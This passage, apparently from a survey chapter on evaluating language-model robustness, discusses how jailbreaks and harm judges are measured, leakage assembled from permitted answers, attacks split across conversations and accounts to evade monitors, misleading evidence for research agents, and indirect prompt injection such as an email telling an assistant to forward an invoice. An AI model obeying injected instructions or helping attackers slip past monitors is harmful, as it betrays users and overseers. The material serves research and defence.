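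This matters because a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. In two experiments, Souly and colleagues found that rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced a model's ability to respond to them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this loss directly and found it much larger for some jailbreaks than for others. The researchers made models refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers, so they did not have to decide whether a recipe for a bomb would work. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not represent real malicious requests. That is a fair limit on the conclusion, but the method lets answers be checked against known correct ones, which the other judges lack.

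As a different precaution, Souly and colleagues selected forbidden requests that anyone with internet access could answer well in under an hour, which makes responses easier to mark and safer to publish. A high score therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the adversary obtained anything hard to find. Most published rates of "harmful" answers measure how often a model gives help of a dangerous kind, not how much injury the answers would cause.

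### Harmful and restricted outputs

Some outputs are either harmful or forbidden by the provider or deployer, but not both. Many are both, though, so it is easy to use one judge for the two categories.

Suleymanov and colleagues describe a healthcare company that changes its policy to allow general wellness advice while still forbidding diagnoses. Before the change, its chatbot was supposed to refuse anything medical, so telling a user that regular sleep helps concentration would have been harmless but restricted. After the change, the same answer is neither harmful nor restricted, although its effect on the user is the same. A judge trained on the old rule will keep flagging the answer, which is why CourtGuard looks up the current policy each time. When Suleymanov and colleagues replaced CourtGuard's safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly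 without further training, compared with 86 for a plain language model.

Information can also be allowed for one user and forbidden for another. Suppose doctors and visitors use the same hospital assistant. A doctor treating an overdose asks how much of a common painkiller damages the liver, and the hospital's policy allows the answer. A visitor asks the identical question, and the policy forbids the answer. If the assistant gives both users the same response, Judge(R, P) must return the same verdict, because its inputs are identical. To detect restricted outputs, the function needs a third input, the context C, which specifies who the user is and which rules apply. It becomes Judge(R, P, C).

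The visitor may be a worried parent who would only benefit from the answer, which would then be restricted but harmless. If someone with bad intentions uses a doctor's account, the assistant follows its rules by answering, and the answer is harmful even though the rules didn't restrict it. A developer who treats the two categories as one would misjudge both cases.

### When the adversary supplies the text

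*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that "any input that leads to harmful content" is a bad definition of an attack, because a person can paste a dangerous text into a chatbot and ask the chatbot to repeat it. The output contains the forbidden material, so a judge that reads only the output will report a violation even though the adversary has learned nothing.

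Xu and colleagues' judge would not catch the trick either, because it never receives the attempted prompt. Testers can still use the original request to judge intent, and use the attempted prompt to set aside whatever the adversary already supplied. If nothing useful remains, the response has not helped anyone. If the model has corrected an error in the text, translated it into a language the adversary can read or filled in a missing step, testers need to judge that addition. This works only if the adversary got the text from somewhere other than the model's own earlier answers.

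An output may be restricted regardless of where its text came from. A company that forbids slurs may not want its chatbot to repeat one even if the user typed it first, because a screenshot would still embarrass the company. Its policy should make clear whether the chatbot can quote slurs, since translators and content moderators need it to.

### How judge errors change the reported rate

Even with a clear rule, a judge makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, the mistakes can outnumber them. If 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 18 harmful responses and 49 harmless ones, 67 in all. The reported rate of harmful responses is then 6.7% instead of the true 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

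In general, if the true rate is p, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a, then the judge reports

q = d·p + a·(1 − p).

With the numbers above, q = 0.05 + 0.85p, so a system that never produced a harmful answer would still appear to fail 5% of the time. The homework assistant in the earlier example could never meet its 1% tolerance. Real improvements also look smaller. If the developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%. When more than a third of responses are harmful, the reported rate is too low, because this judge's missed violations outnumber its false alarms.

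These error rates are realistic for good judges. Suleymanov and colleagues tested judges on human-labelled responses produced by nine attack methods. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, detected 90.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the rest, which would give 8.6% in the example. WildGuard detected more violations (94.2%) but wrongly flagged 15.4% of the rest, which would give 17%. Plain refusals are easier to judge than these responses, so the inflation would probably be smaller in a test full of refusals.

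Testers who know the judge's error rates can estimate the true violation rate as p = (q − a)/(d − a), where q is the share of responses flagged, a is the false-alarm rate and d is the share of violations the judge catches. Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. When violations are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 4%, the same 67 flags would imply a true rate of about 3.1%, and if it were 6%, about 0.8%. An attack can also change the judge's error rates by filling responses with role-play and other irrelevant text. It is often simpler for people to read all 67 flagged responses, which would reveal the 49 false alarms, and then check a sample of the other 933 for missed violations.

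### When the defence and the evaluation share a judge

Many systems filter their responses with a model that checks for forbidden content. Evaluating such a system with the same model is circular. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence runs the evaluator's judge internally and blocks everything it flags. Every response that reaches the tester has already passed the judge, so the measured failure rate is zero by definition.

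If the judge from the previous example filters responses before they reach users, it blocks 67 of the 1,000, including 49 harmless ones, and lets two harmful ones through. Assuming the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, an evaluation that uses it reports a 0% rate of harmful responses reaching users, when the true rate is 0.2%. That error is small, but an adversary who finds a style of response that the filter doesn't recognise as harmful could get a harmful answer to every request, and the evaluation would still report 0%.

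Two judges can also make the same mistakes because they have similar training data or instructions, so using a different model doesn't ensure an independent check. Human review of a sample that includes unflagged responses is more independent, especially if the reviewers concentrate on the responses that successful attackers would want. But people make mistakes too, and Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working design.

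### Clear tasks and ambiguous policies

The OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of rule and judge can affect a result about robustness. The researchers tested whether a model resists attacks better when it spends more computation on reasoning before answering. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, and varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn the models about them.

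Some of the tasks had an unambiguous test of failure. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the adversary controlled. The adversary tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model answered a question from a web page where the testers had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". People and the automated judge agreed on every verdict that was compared in this task. In most of these settings, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The adversary still did well in some white-box tests, where it could optimise the numbers that represent words inside the model.

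The results were different for forbidden requests from StrongREJECT. Another language model had up to 25 attempts to rewrite each request, learning from its failures. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, and extra reasoning by the target hardly helped. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the StrongREJECT judge and OpenAI's policies. The attacking model often began by removing the malicious purpose from the request, which left a neutral question that the policies allowed. The judge compared the target's answer with the original request, so it counted the answer as a violation.

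A second attack filled the prompt with examples of a model complying. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on the ordinary requests and up to 25% when the testers put the requests in the past tense. More reasoning again seemed to give little benefit. One supposed violation, in which Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal, described how people plagiarised academic work in the past, for example by copying text without citing it.

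Comparing a response with the original request prevents an adversary from disguising a dangerous answer, but these cases show that it can also make ordinary information count as a violation because someone with bad intentions wanted it. The policy condition that Chen and colleagues add would exclude such answers if the policy is clear about them. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI wrote the policies and has an interest in that explanation. Sample responses also cannot show how many of the successes it accounts for.

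Two other experiments suggest that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. With a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks and 60 forbidden requests, the models' scores improved almost steadily as reasoning increased, even though the testers used the same StrongREJECT judge. So extra reasoning failed mainly against an attacker who could change the question. In the other experiment, forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and expert human judges assessed the results. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. Of the prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning helped with these policies too, but the success rate showed no sign of approaching zero.

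Later work found limits to how much extra inference-time compute improves robustness. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it also helped smaller open models, but that more reasoning made the models less robust when an adversary could read the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute improves robustness more in models that are already robust.

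### Whether an ambiguous rule can be violated

Zaremba and colleagues compare a policy to a law and the model to a judge who applies it. Their study tested only how the model applies the policy and left writing the policy to others. Any definition of robustness that counts violations has a problem if careful people who know the policy disagree about whether a response breaks it. There may then be no correct answer for an automated grader to find, and so no definite failure rate.

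The usual reply is that clear cases are enough. A rule against "dangerous instructions" has uncertain edges, but a complete, working method for making a nerve agent violates it on any reasonable reading. Rando and colleagues stress that harmful content has no formal definition, but they accept that when the potential harm is clear and immediate, it is valuable to show that a model can be made to produce such content. People also agree more often than the hard cases suggest. Three annotators who applied the MLCommons policy to the attack responses in the *CourtGuard* study reached an agreement score of 0.786, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

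Testers can account for disagreement among reviewers by reporting the failure rate as a range. If all the reviewers agree that 12 of 1,000 responses break the rule but disagree about another 30, the failure rate is between 1.2% and 4.2%. The system fails a tolerance of 1% and passes one of 5%, regardless of how the disputes are settled. With a tolerance of 3%, the result depends on the disputed cases, which the author of the rule has to decide because a more accurate automated judge would not help.

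Tests that count only clear cases give better evidence that a system fails than that it is safe. An adversary, like the attacking model in OpenAI's study, may move towards requests where it is unclear whether a rule applies, because the system is more likely to answer them. The system could then have a low rate of clear violations and still give many disputed answers, some of them useful to the adversary. Developers can respond by ruling on each disputed case and adding the decision to the policy before the next test. They should not count the earlier answer as a breach of a rule that didn't yet exist, but it was still a harmful output if it would help someone cause injury.

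## Harm assembled from permitted answers

Even a perfect judge of single responses can miss a leak. Suppose a museum has four storerooms, one north and one south on each of two floors, and forbids its visitor assistant to reveal which one holds a certain painting. A visitor asks about building work and learns that both ground-floor rooms are empty for repairs. In another conversation, the same visitor asks about the sculpture collection and learns that it fills the north rooms. Neither answer mentions the painting or breaks a rule, but together they tell the visitor that the painting is in the upper south room.

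### Why better filters are not enough

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that no filter can reliably judge a model's output by its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all the code a model might write.

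The second argument is that if a user can make the model encode its output in a way only the user can reverse, any innocent-looking string might encode a forbidden text. A filter would then have to block everything to guarantee that no forbidden text gets through.

Both results describe the worst case. The researchers concede that Rice's theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and that the encoding proof assumes the model carries out the encoding correctly. A provider that tolerates some failures doesn't need a perfect filter.

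Their third argument is harder to answer because it applies even if the filter is perfect. A user who knows how the parts of a forbidden output fit together can collect them in separate conversations, and each part may be permissible on its own. A provider could prevent this by allowing only answers from an approved list, but the model would then hardly be general-purpose.

### Leakage as a change in belief

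Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the adversary learns. They distinguish a security adversary, who wants a particular forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants the answer to a forbidden question and can use any response that helps. A security adversary either gets the output or doesn't. An inferential adversary starts with some belief about the answer, asks k questions, and ends with a revised belief. The score is

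s(q, h) = Σ p(a | h, q) · log [ p(a | h, q) / p(a | q) ],

where the sum runs over every answer a in A. Here q is the forbidden question, A is the set of answers that the adversary must not learn, and h is the record of the k questions and responses. The adversary gives answer a the probability p(a | q) before the exchange and p(a | h, q) after it.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so uncertainty about which of four equally likely storerooms holds the painting is 2 bits. In the museum, A contains only the room where the painting is.

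| Stage | Belief in the correct room | Uncertainty left | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the questions | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| After the answer about repairs | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| After the answer about sculpture | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

The first answer scores only half a bit because the formula multiplies the logarithm by the adversary's final belief. Without that weight, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although the first rise leaves the adversary almost sure that the correct answer is wrong. The score also ignores false conclusions, so it would record no leak from the museum if the visitor wrongly became convinced that the painting was on the ground floor.

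### Information Censorship and its cost

Glukhov and colleagues turn the score into a requirement on the system, which they call Information Censorship. In simplified notation, it is

max E[ s(q, h) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the responses the system might give and ε is the most leakage allowed. The maximum runs over every choice of k questions and every starting belief in a set Φ. This fits the general definition of robustness given earlier, with Φ describing the class of adversaries, k their budget and ε the tolerance.

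Because nobody can check every combination of k questions, the researchers prove that if each response on its own leaks at most ε on average, k responses leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero if, for example, the true answer fully determines each response.

In the museum, each answer alone scores 0.5 bits and the two together score 2. The rule still holds because its proof averages over all the responses the adversary thought possible, including those that would have ruled out the correct room and scored nothing. On average, each answer leaks 0.25 bits and the pair leaks 0.5. But the visitor knows exactly where the painting is, so a low limit on average leakage doesn't exclude complete disclosure in a particular case.

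To show that a safeguard can meet the requirement, they adapt randomised response, a method that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The system returns the model's real response with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty message. They set

t = min( ε / L, 1 ),

where L is the largest average leakage that any single question could cause without the safeguard. If L is 0.25 bits and ε is 0.025, t is 0.1, so the system answers one question in ten. Assuming that empty messages are worth nothing, they prove that the system's expected usefulness also falls to t times its former value. Honest users lose nine answers out of ten as well.

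The system has to answer even fewer questions if people can repeat them. Someone who asks the same question in ten separate conversations has a 65% chance of getting at least one real response. To guarantee the 0.025-bit limit over all ten, the system would have to answer only one question in a hundred.

Other safeguards might do better than this one, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what honest users can learn from any system that meets the requirement for single responses. The limit is tighter the closer the answer to an honest question is to the answer to a forbidden one, so it need not restrict what someone asking about tides can learn, but it may greatly restrict what a virology student can. Applying any of this to a real product would require estimating L, which depends on what every adversary already believes and what every possible question would reveal.

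### The 2024 experiment

Their experiment avoided that difficulty by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. The questions came from WMDP, a proxy benchmark for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each served as the adversary against the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which had filters on its inputs and outputs. After typically six exchanges, the researchers measured how much the small model's probability for the correct option had changed.

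They compared an adversary who asked only indirect questions with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method.

| Adversary's model | Subject | Leakage, indirect questions | Leakage, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

All the differences except Mistral's in chemistry were statistically significant. The indirect questions also triggered the filters less often. In biology with Mistral, they did so 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so 0.95 could mean 0.95 bits or, if the logarithm is natural, about 1.4 bits. The models are old now, but the experiment showed that an adversary can gain more from permitted answers than from trying to extract a forbidden one.

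*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an adversary needs to learn a secret. An adversary who accepts a probability e of being wrong needs at least log(1/e) / I queries, where I is the information about the secret in each response. At 0.1 bits per response and a 1% chance of error, the adversary needs at least 67 queries.

### Combinations of safe models

An adversary can also collect answers from different systems. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) defines an adversary who has a set of models and a test that recognises the desired malicious output. In each round, the adversary chooses a model and a prompt and can use all earlier responses to do so. The adversary wins if any output passes the test within a fixed number of rounds.

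In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get language models to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most capable models, nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B usually complied but wrote poor code. Neither model alone succeeded on more than about 3% of the 300 tasks, but together they succeeded on 43%. Claude contributed ordinary, secure code, which no rule forbids. GPT-4 judged the results, and the researchers acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges.

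Claude was safe because it refused, while Llama was safe because it lacked the skill. Testing either model alone would have accurately shown a low failure rate. A claim of robustness against this adversary therefore has to specify which other models the adversary can use, and the claim can become false when another company releases a new model.

### Harm across conversations and accounts

More recent studies count harm per user or per campaign instead of per response. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) lists the components of a harmful product and records how many of them one user has obtained across all conversations. The study tested nine models on two products, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, and counted an attempt as a success if the user obtained at least half the components. The success rate was 18.7% when the user asked for everything in one message, 26% when the requests were spread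 over one conversation, and 37.4% over several. For some models, including GPT-5.4, using separate conversations made no meaningful difference.

Isak and Dressman call the 50% threshold a convention, and their component lists can produce odd scores. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page in the phishing test, yet it received credit for a page without "demo" labels in 21.7% of its runs. Output that earns half the points on a list may be useless to a criminal or may provide nearly everything they need.

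A detector that read each conversation separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while one that combined each user's results found 75.0%. The second detector groups results by user ID, so an adversary could evade it by opening more accounts.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) try to detect attacks split across accounts with a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. They hid hacking exercises in simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, the best monitor that checked each conversation separately caught 55%.

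Here "caught" means that the monitor refused at least one harmful request, perhaps after the adversary had obtained most of what they wanted. The researchers therefore also report how many harmful steps came before the refusal, and they say that their monitor does not solve the problem. Its false alarm rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless conversations a day. Attacks are also rare in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, where only 109 messages in about 1,100 conversations belong to attacks.

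### Information and ability

Whether a permitted answer leaks anything depends on what the adversary could have found elsewhere. If the museum prints the painting's location in its catalogue, the assistant reveals nothing new to a visitor who has read it. The leakage formula accounts for this through the adversary's starting belief, but in the 2024 experiment that belief came from a small model answering from memory, so some of the measured leakage may have been textbook material. Testers could correct for this by letting the adversary search the internet before they record its starting belief.

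A better starting belief does not solve the other problem, which is that someone can know the right answer and still be unable to act on it. An alternative is to measure added ability, often called uplift, meaning how much more an adversary can do with the system than with existing tools. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of tasks T as

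Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

The first term is the share of tasks that an adversary completes by attacking a strong, guarded model. The second is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. The tasks must be too hard for the weak model, because otherwise attacking the strong one adds nothing. They must also be tasks that guarded models refuse and that a strong model without safeguards could complete. Many existing tests are too easy for the weak model. Most of the models tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench with a simple jailbreak.

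The researchers kept only 50 of 4,800 candidate biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, up to 18.7% under jailbreaks, and 50.6% when the adversary used only indirect questions. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks did slightly better than indirect questions (88.7% compared with 82.0%). Because the researchers chose questions that weak models got wrong, these results show that large gains are possible but not how common they are. The questions were multiple-choice, with answers fixed by agreement among three models, so the study measured ability only as knowledge.

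Two studies measured how much language models help novices with biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based problems as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

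The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Participants with language models got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models' help multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

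The trial also ran the models without their safety classifiers, so it measured what the models could add if those safeguards failed, not how well the safeguards work. Measuring robustness would require another group that had the guarded system and tried to get round its restrictions. A requirement on added ability would then compare what adversaries achieve in two runs, one with the guarded system and one without it.

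Such a requirement needs a fixed baseline. If a system is always compared with currently available tools, the ability it adds shrinks whenever a competitor releases something equally dangerous, even though nobody is safer. Ten successive products could each raise an adversary's chance of success by one percentage point and pass a two-point limit, yet together raise it by ten points.

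## Incorrect outputs and hijacked actions

An incorrect output usually harms the user, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model usually harms other people. Suppose someone asks an assistant which supplier they still owe money, the assistant bases its answer on a forged reminder in their email, and they pay a fraudster. The answer is a failure because it is wrong for the task the user set, even though it breaks no rule about content and might have been true at another time.

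The same output can be what one person wants and wrong for another, so a definition has to specify whose task counts. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give the example of a hiring manager whose software checks whether applicants have three years' experience with a programming tool. An applicant without the experience can hide white text on a white background in a CV to make the model answer "yes". The applicant wants that answer, but it is wrong because the manager asked the question and needs to know whether the applicant has the experience.

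*AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by where the malicious instruction enters. In direct injection, the user is the adversary and tries to override the developer's instructions, which makes the attack hard to tell apart from a jailbreak. In indirect injection, the user's request is harmless and the adversary plants the instruction in content the system will read.

### Rewording a question

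The closest descendant of the classical test changes a question's wording and checks that the answer stays right. If y is the correct answer to a question x, and M(x) is the set of all texts that ask the same thing, the requirement is

f(x′) = y for every x′ in M(x).

This condition has the same form as the classical one, with M(x) replacing the images within ε of x. It makes sense for questions with one correct answer, but not for a request to write a letter. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) describe robustness as the degree to which an output stays "stable or correct" when the input changes, including through typos and paraphrases. The condition above requires correctness because a model can be stable and wrong.

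A norm cannot define M(x) for text, because sentences vary in length and there is no halfway point between two words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Its method deletes tokens at random from many copies of a text, classifies each shortened copy and takes the most common label. Two texts that share most of their tokens often shrink to the same fragments, so if one label leads by a wide enough margin, there is a radius within which, with high probability, no combination of edits changes the result.

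Such a certificate suits topic classification, because changing a few words rarely turns a long article about football into one about politics, but it doesn't suit question answering, where a single word can reverse the meaning. For example, "Is it safe to drive after taking these tablets?" may have the opposite answer if "after" is changed to "before", and a model certified to answer both versions the same way would then get one wrong.

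Testers can also list the allowed changes. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), they make one list of edits that preserve a text's meaning, such as synonyms, and another of edits that change it, such as negations and different quantities. The software then checks that every edit on the first list moves the text's numerical representation less than any edit on the second. The check is exact, but it covers only the listed edits, and nobody can list every way of asking a question. Certificates based on synonyms have the same limit, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that extending them to arbitrary word substitutions would be hard because most of those destroy the sentence's meaning.

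Without a certificate, researchers test samples of rewordings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos and spacing errors, stray characters around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. They counted a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. A language model checked samples of every kind of change, experts checked the riskiest kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The most damaging word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it would probably do better in normal use. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and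 may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

Averages like these may not show how much an adversary could lower a model's accuracy. Suppose two models are each right half the time. The first answers the same half of the questions correctly whatever the wording, while the second answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. An adversary who chooses each question's wording leaves the first model at 50% but reduces the second to 0%. Romanou and colleagues distinguish these patterns by splitting the variance of correctness into variance between questions, which accounts for all of the first model's, and variance within questions, which accounts for all of the second's. In their experiments, within-question variance made up as much as half of a model's total. They ran each prompt only once, so this figure also includes ordinary randomness in the model's answers.

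People asking their own questions have no reason to choose wordings that produce wrong answers, so for them these tests measure reliability. The results are relevant to adversarial robustness when the writer of a text benefits from the error, such as a seller who words a listing to get past a model that screens for counterfeit goods.

### Misleading evidence

An adversary can also add a false document to the material a system searches, without changing the question. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this on research agents, which search a collection of documents repeatedly before answering. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records, such as certificate entries and delivery logs, lead to the right supplier, but no single record names it as the answer.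 The researchers ran every task twice. The only change in the second run was one added ordinary-looking document, which in this task named the wrong supplier.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Share of solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
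| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The false document contains no instruction, so this is not prompt injection. The requirement is that the answer stay correct given all the evidence, not that it stay the same, because new evidence often should change it. Testers could check correctness here because the original records contradict the false claim.

GPT-5.4 could usually detect the contradiction. When the researchers gave it all the relevant records at once, with no need to search, it answered every task correctly without the false document and 91 of 100 with it. When it had to search, it found at least one truthful record in every task, but the false document reduced its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100 in the run used for these follow-up tests. Instructions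 that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67, but whoever wrote them knew what the attack looked like. Among the tasks it had solved, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer in 54.3% when the claim appeared to come from an anonymous forum post and in 84.0% when it appeared to come from a trade publication.

The drops are this large partly because of the test's design, in which only the false document stated an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right instead of 12. True answers often appear in plain words on the open web too, so the drops are closer to a bad case than a typical one. A different kind of test provides some evidence that the weakness is broader. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measures resistance to misleading material in the prompt, mainly worked examples, and Gemini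 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to resist less.

### From an email to an action

A wrong answer has to fool a person before it does damage, but an agent can do damage directly. Suppose Maya asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The software gives the model the developer's instructions, Maya's request and a list of tools for reading, sending and forwarding email. The model calls the reading tool, and the software adds the text of the messages to the prompt. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward Maya's latest invoice to an outside address. The model chooses its next action based on everything in the prompt. If it treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, it forwards the invoice and then writes a good summary.

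*AttriGuard* (2026) writes each step of this loop as

Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ),

which means that the model π draws its next action Aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the history Hₜ. The history contains the user's task, the earlier actions and everything the tools returned. The stranger's sentence is therefore an input to the same calculation as Maya's request. It need not make the assistant call a different tool. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that an injected instruction can also alter the details the model gives a tool, such as the recipient of a reply, or the way it interprets a result.

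Liu and colleagues define the attack in terms of two tasks. The target task consists of an instruction s and data x, and the application normally returns f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ joins two texts. The attacker cannot change s but replaces x with compromised data x̃. The attack succeeds if f(s ⊕ x̃) accomplishes the attacker's chosen task "instead of the target task". This definition fits the CV example, where the model can answer only yes or no, but it fits Maya's assistant badly because the assistant did both her task and the attacker's.

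A newer formalisation, *On Task, Off Track* (2026), avoids the problem. It starts with the set of documents an attacker could produce by inserting instructions at a given place without changing the original content. Each attack has a target outcome and a list of conditions that make that outcome a violation. For Maya, the condition would be that an invoice goes to the outside address, whether or not she also gets her summary.

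### Whose instructions take priority

Developers try to settle conflicts between instructions with an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. *On Task, Off Track* describes it as placing the developer's system instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in third-party content. Under this order, Maya cannot lift a developer's ban on sending attachments outside the company, and a stranger's email cannot override her instruction not to forward anything.

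This hierarchy resolves conflicts, but forwarding an invoice does not conflict with a request for a summary. The hierarchy therefore also needs a rule that third-party text has no authority of its own, and that the assistant may act on it only as far as the user has delegated the decision. Users often delegate a lot. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes context-dependent tasks, in which an agent must act on what it reads, for example by following a configuration file. If Maya writes "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the landlord's requests become part of her task, and a filter that removed every instruction from the email would make the task impossible.

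Agents are also easier to attack when users delegate more decisions to them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own injection attacks, sorts tasks by how much the user leaves open. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action to the agent, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

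Developers can train models to follow the hierarchy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reduces the risk of injection without eliminating it, and that most of the evidence comes from models answering single prompts, not from deployed agents.

### The two-run requirement

What Maya needs from her assistant is a two-run requirement: if only the untrusted content changes, the assistant's actions must not change beyond what her task permits. Let t be the trusted input, meaning the developer's instructions and Maya's request, and let u be the text an adversary controls. A(t, u) is the sequence of actions that follows. The strictest version is

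A(t, u) = A(t, u′) for every u and u′.

This is a form of non-interference, an idea from computer security originally meant to protect secrets by requiring that what an observer sees does not depend on them. Here the untrusted text takes the place of the secret, and the assistant's actions take the place of what the observer sees.

Strict non-interference would rule out many useful assistants. If Maya lets anyone who emails her book a free slot in her calendar, a stranger's email ought to change what the assistant does. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, deals with a similar problem by comparing the real agent with a reference agent, which carries out the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Applied to actions, with R for the reference agent, the idea gives a weaker requirement:

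for every u′ there is some u″ such that A(t, u′) = R(t, u″).

The definition allows an adversary to cause only actions that some email could also cause in a reference assistant that treats emails purely as information. A stranger can get a booking by asking openly, so hiding an instruction to make one gains the adversary nothing. If the task is to manage bookings, no email would make the reference assistant forward an invoice, so forwarding one is a violation.

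Dongol applies the comparison only to leaks, not to actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file. In one example, a user lets the assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction that extracts the calendar passes the test, because a genuine request would have extracted it too. An instruction that also extracts a password reset code fails. Arguably, the first attack should fail as well, since the email was not a meeting request and the assistant had no permission to answer it. The comparison misses this breach of the user's instructions because it measures what the adversary gains, and here the adversary gains nothing extra.

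### Separating control from data

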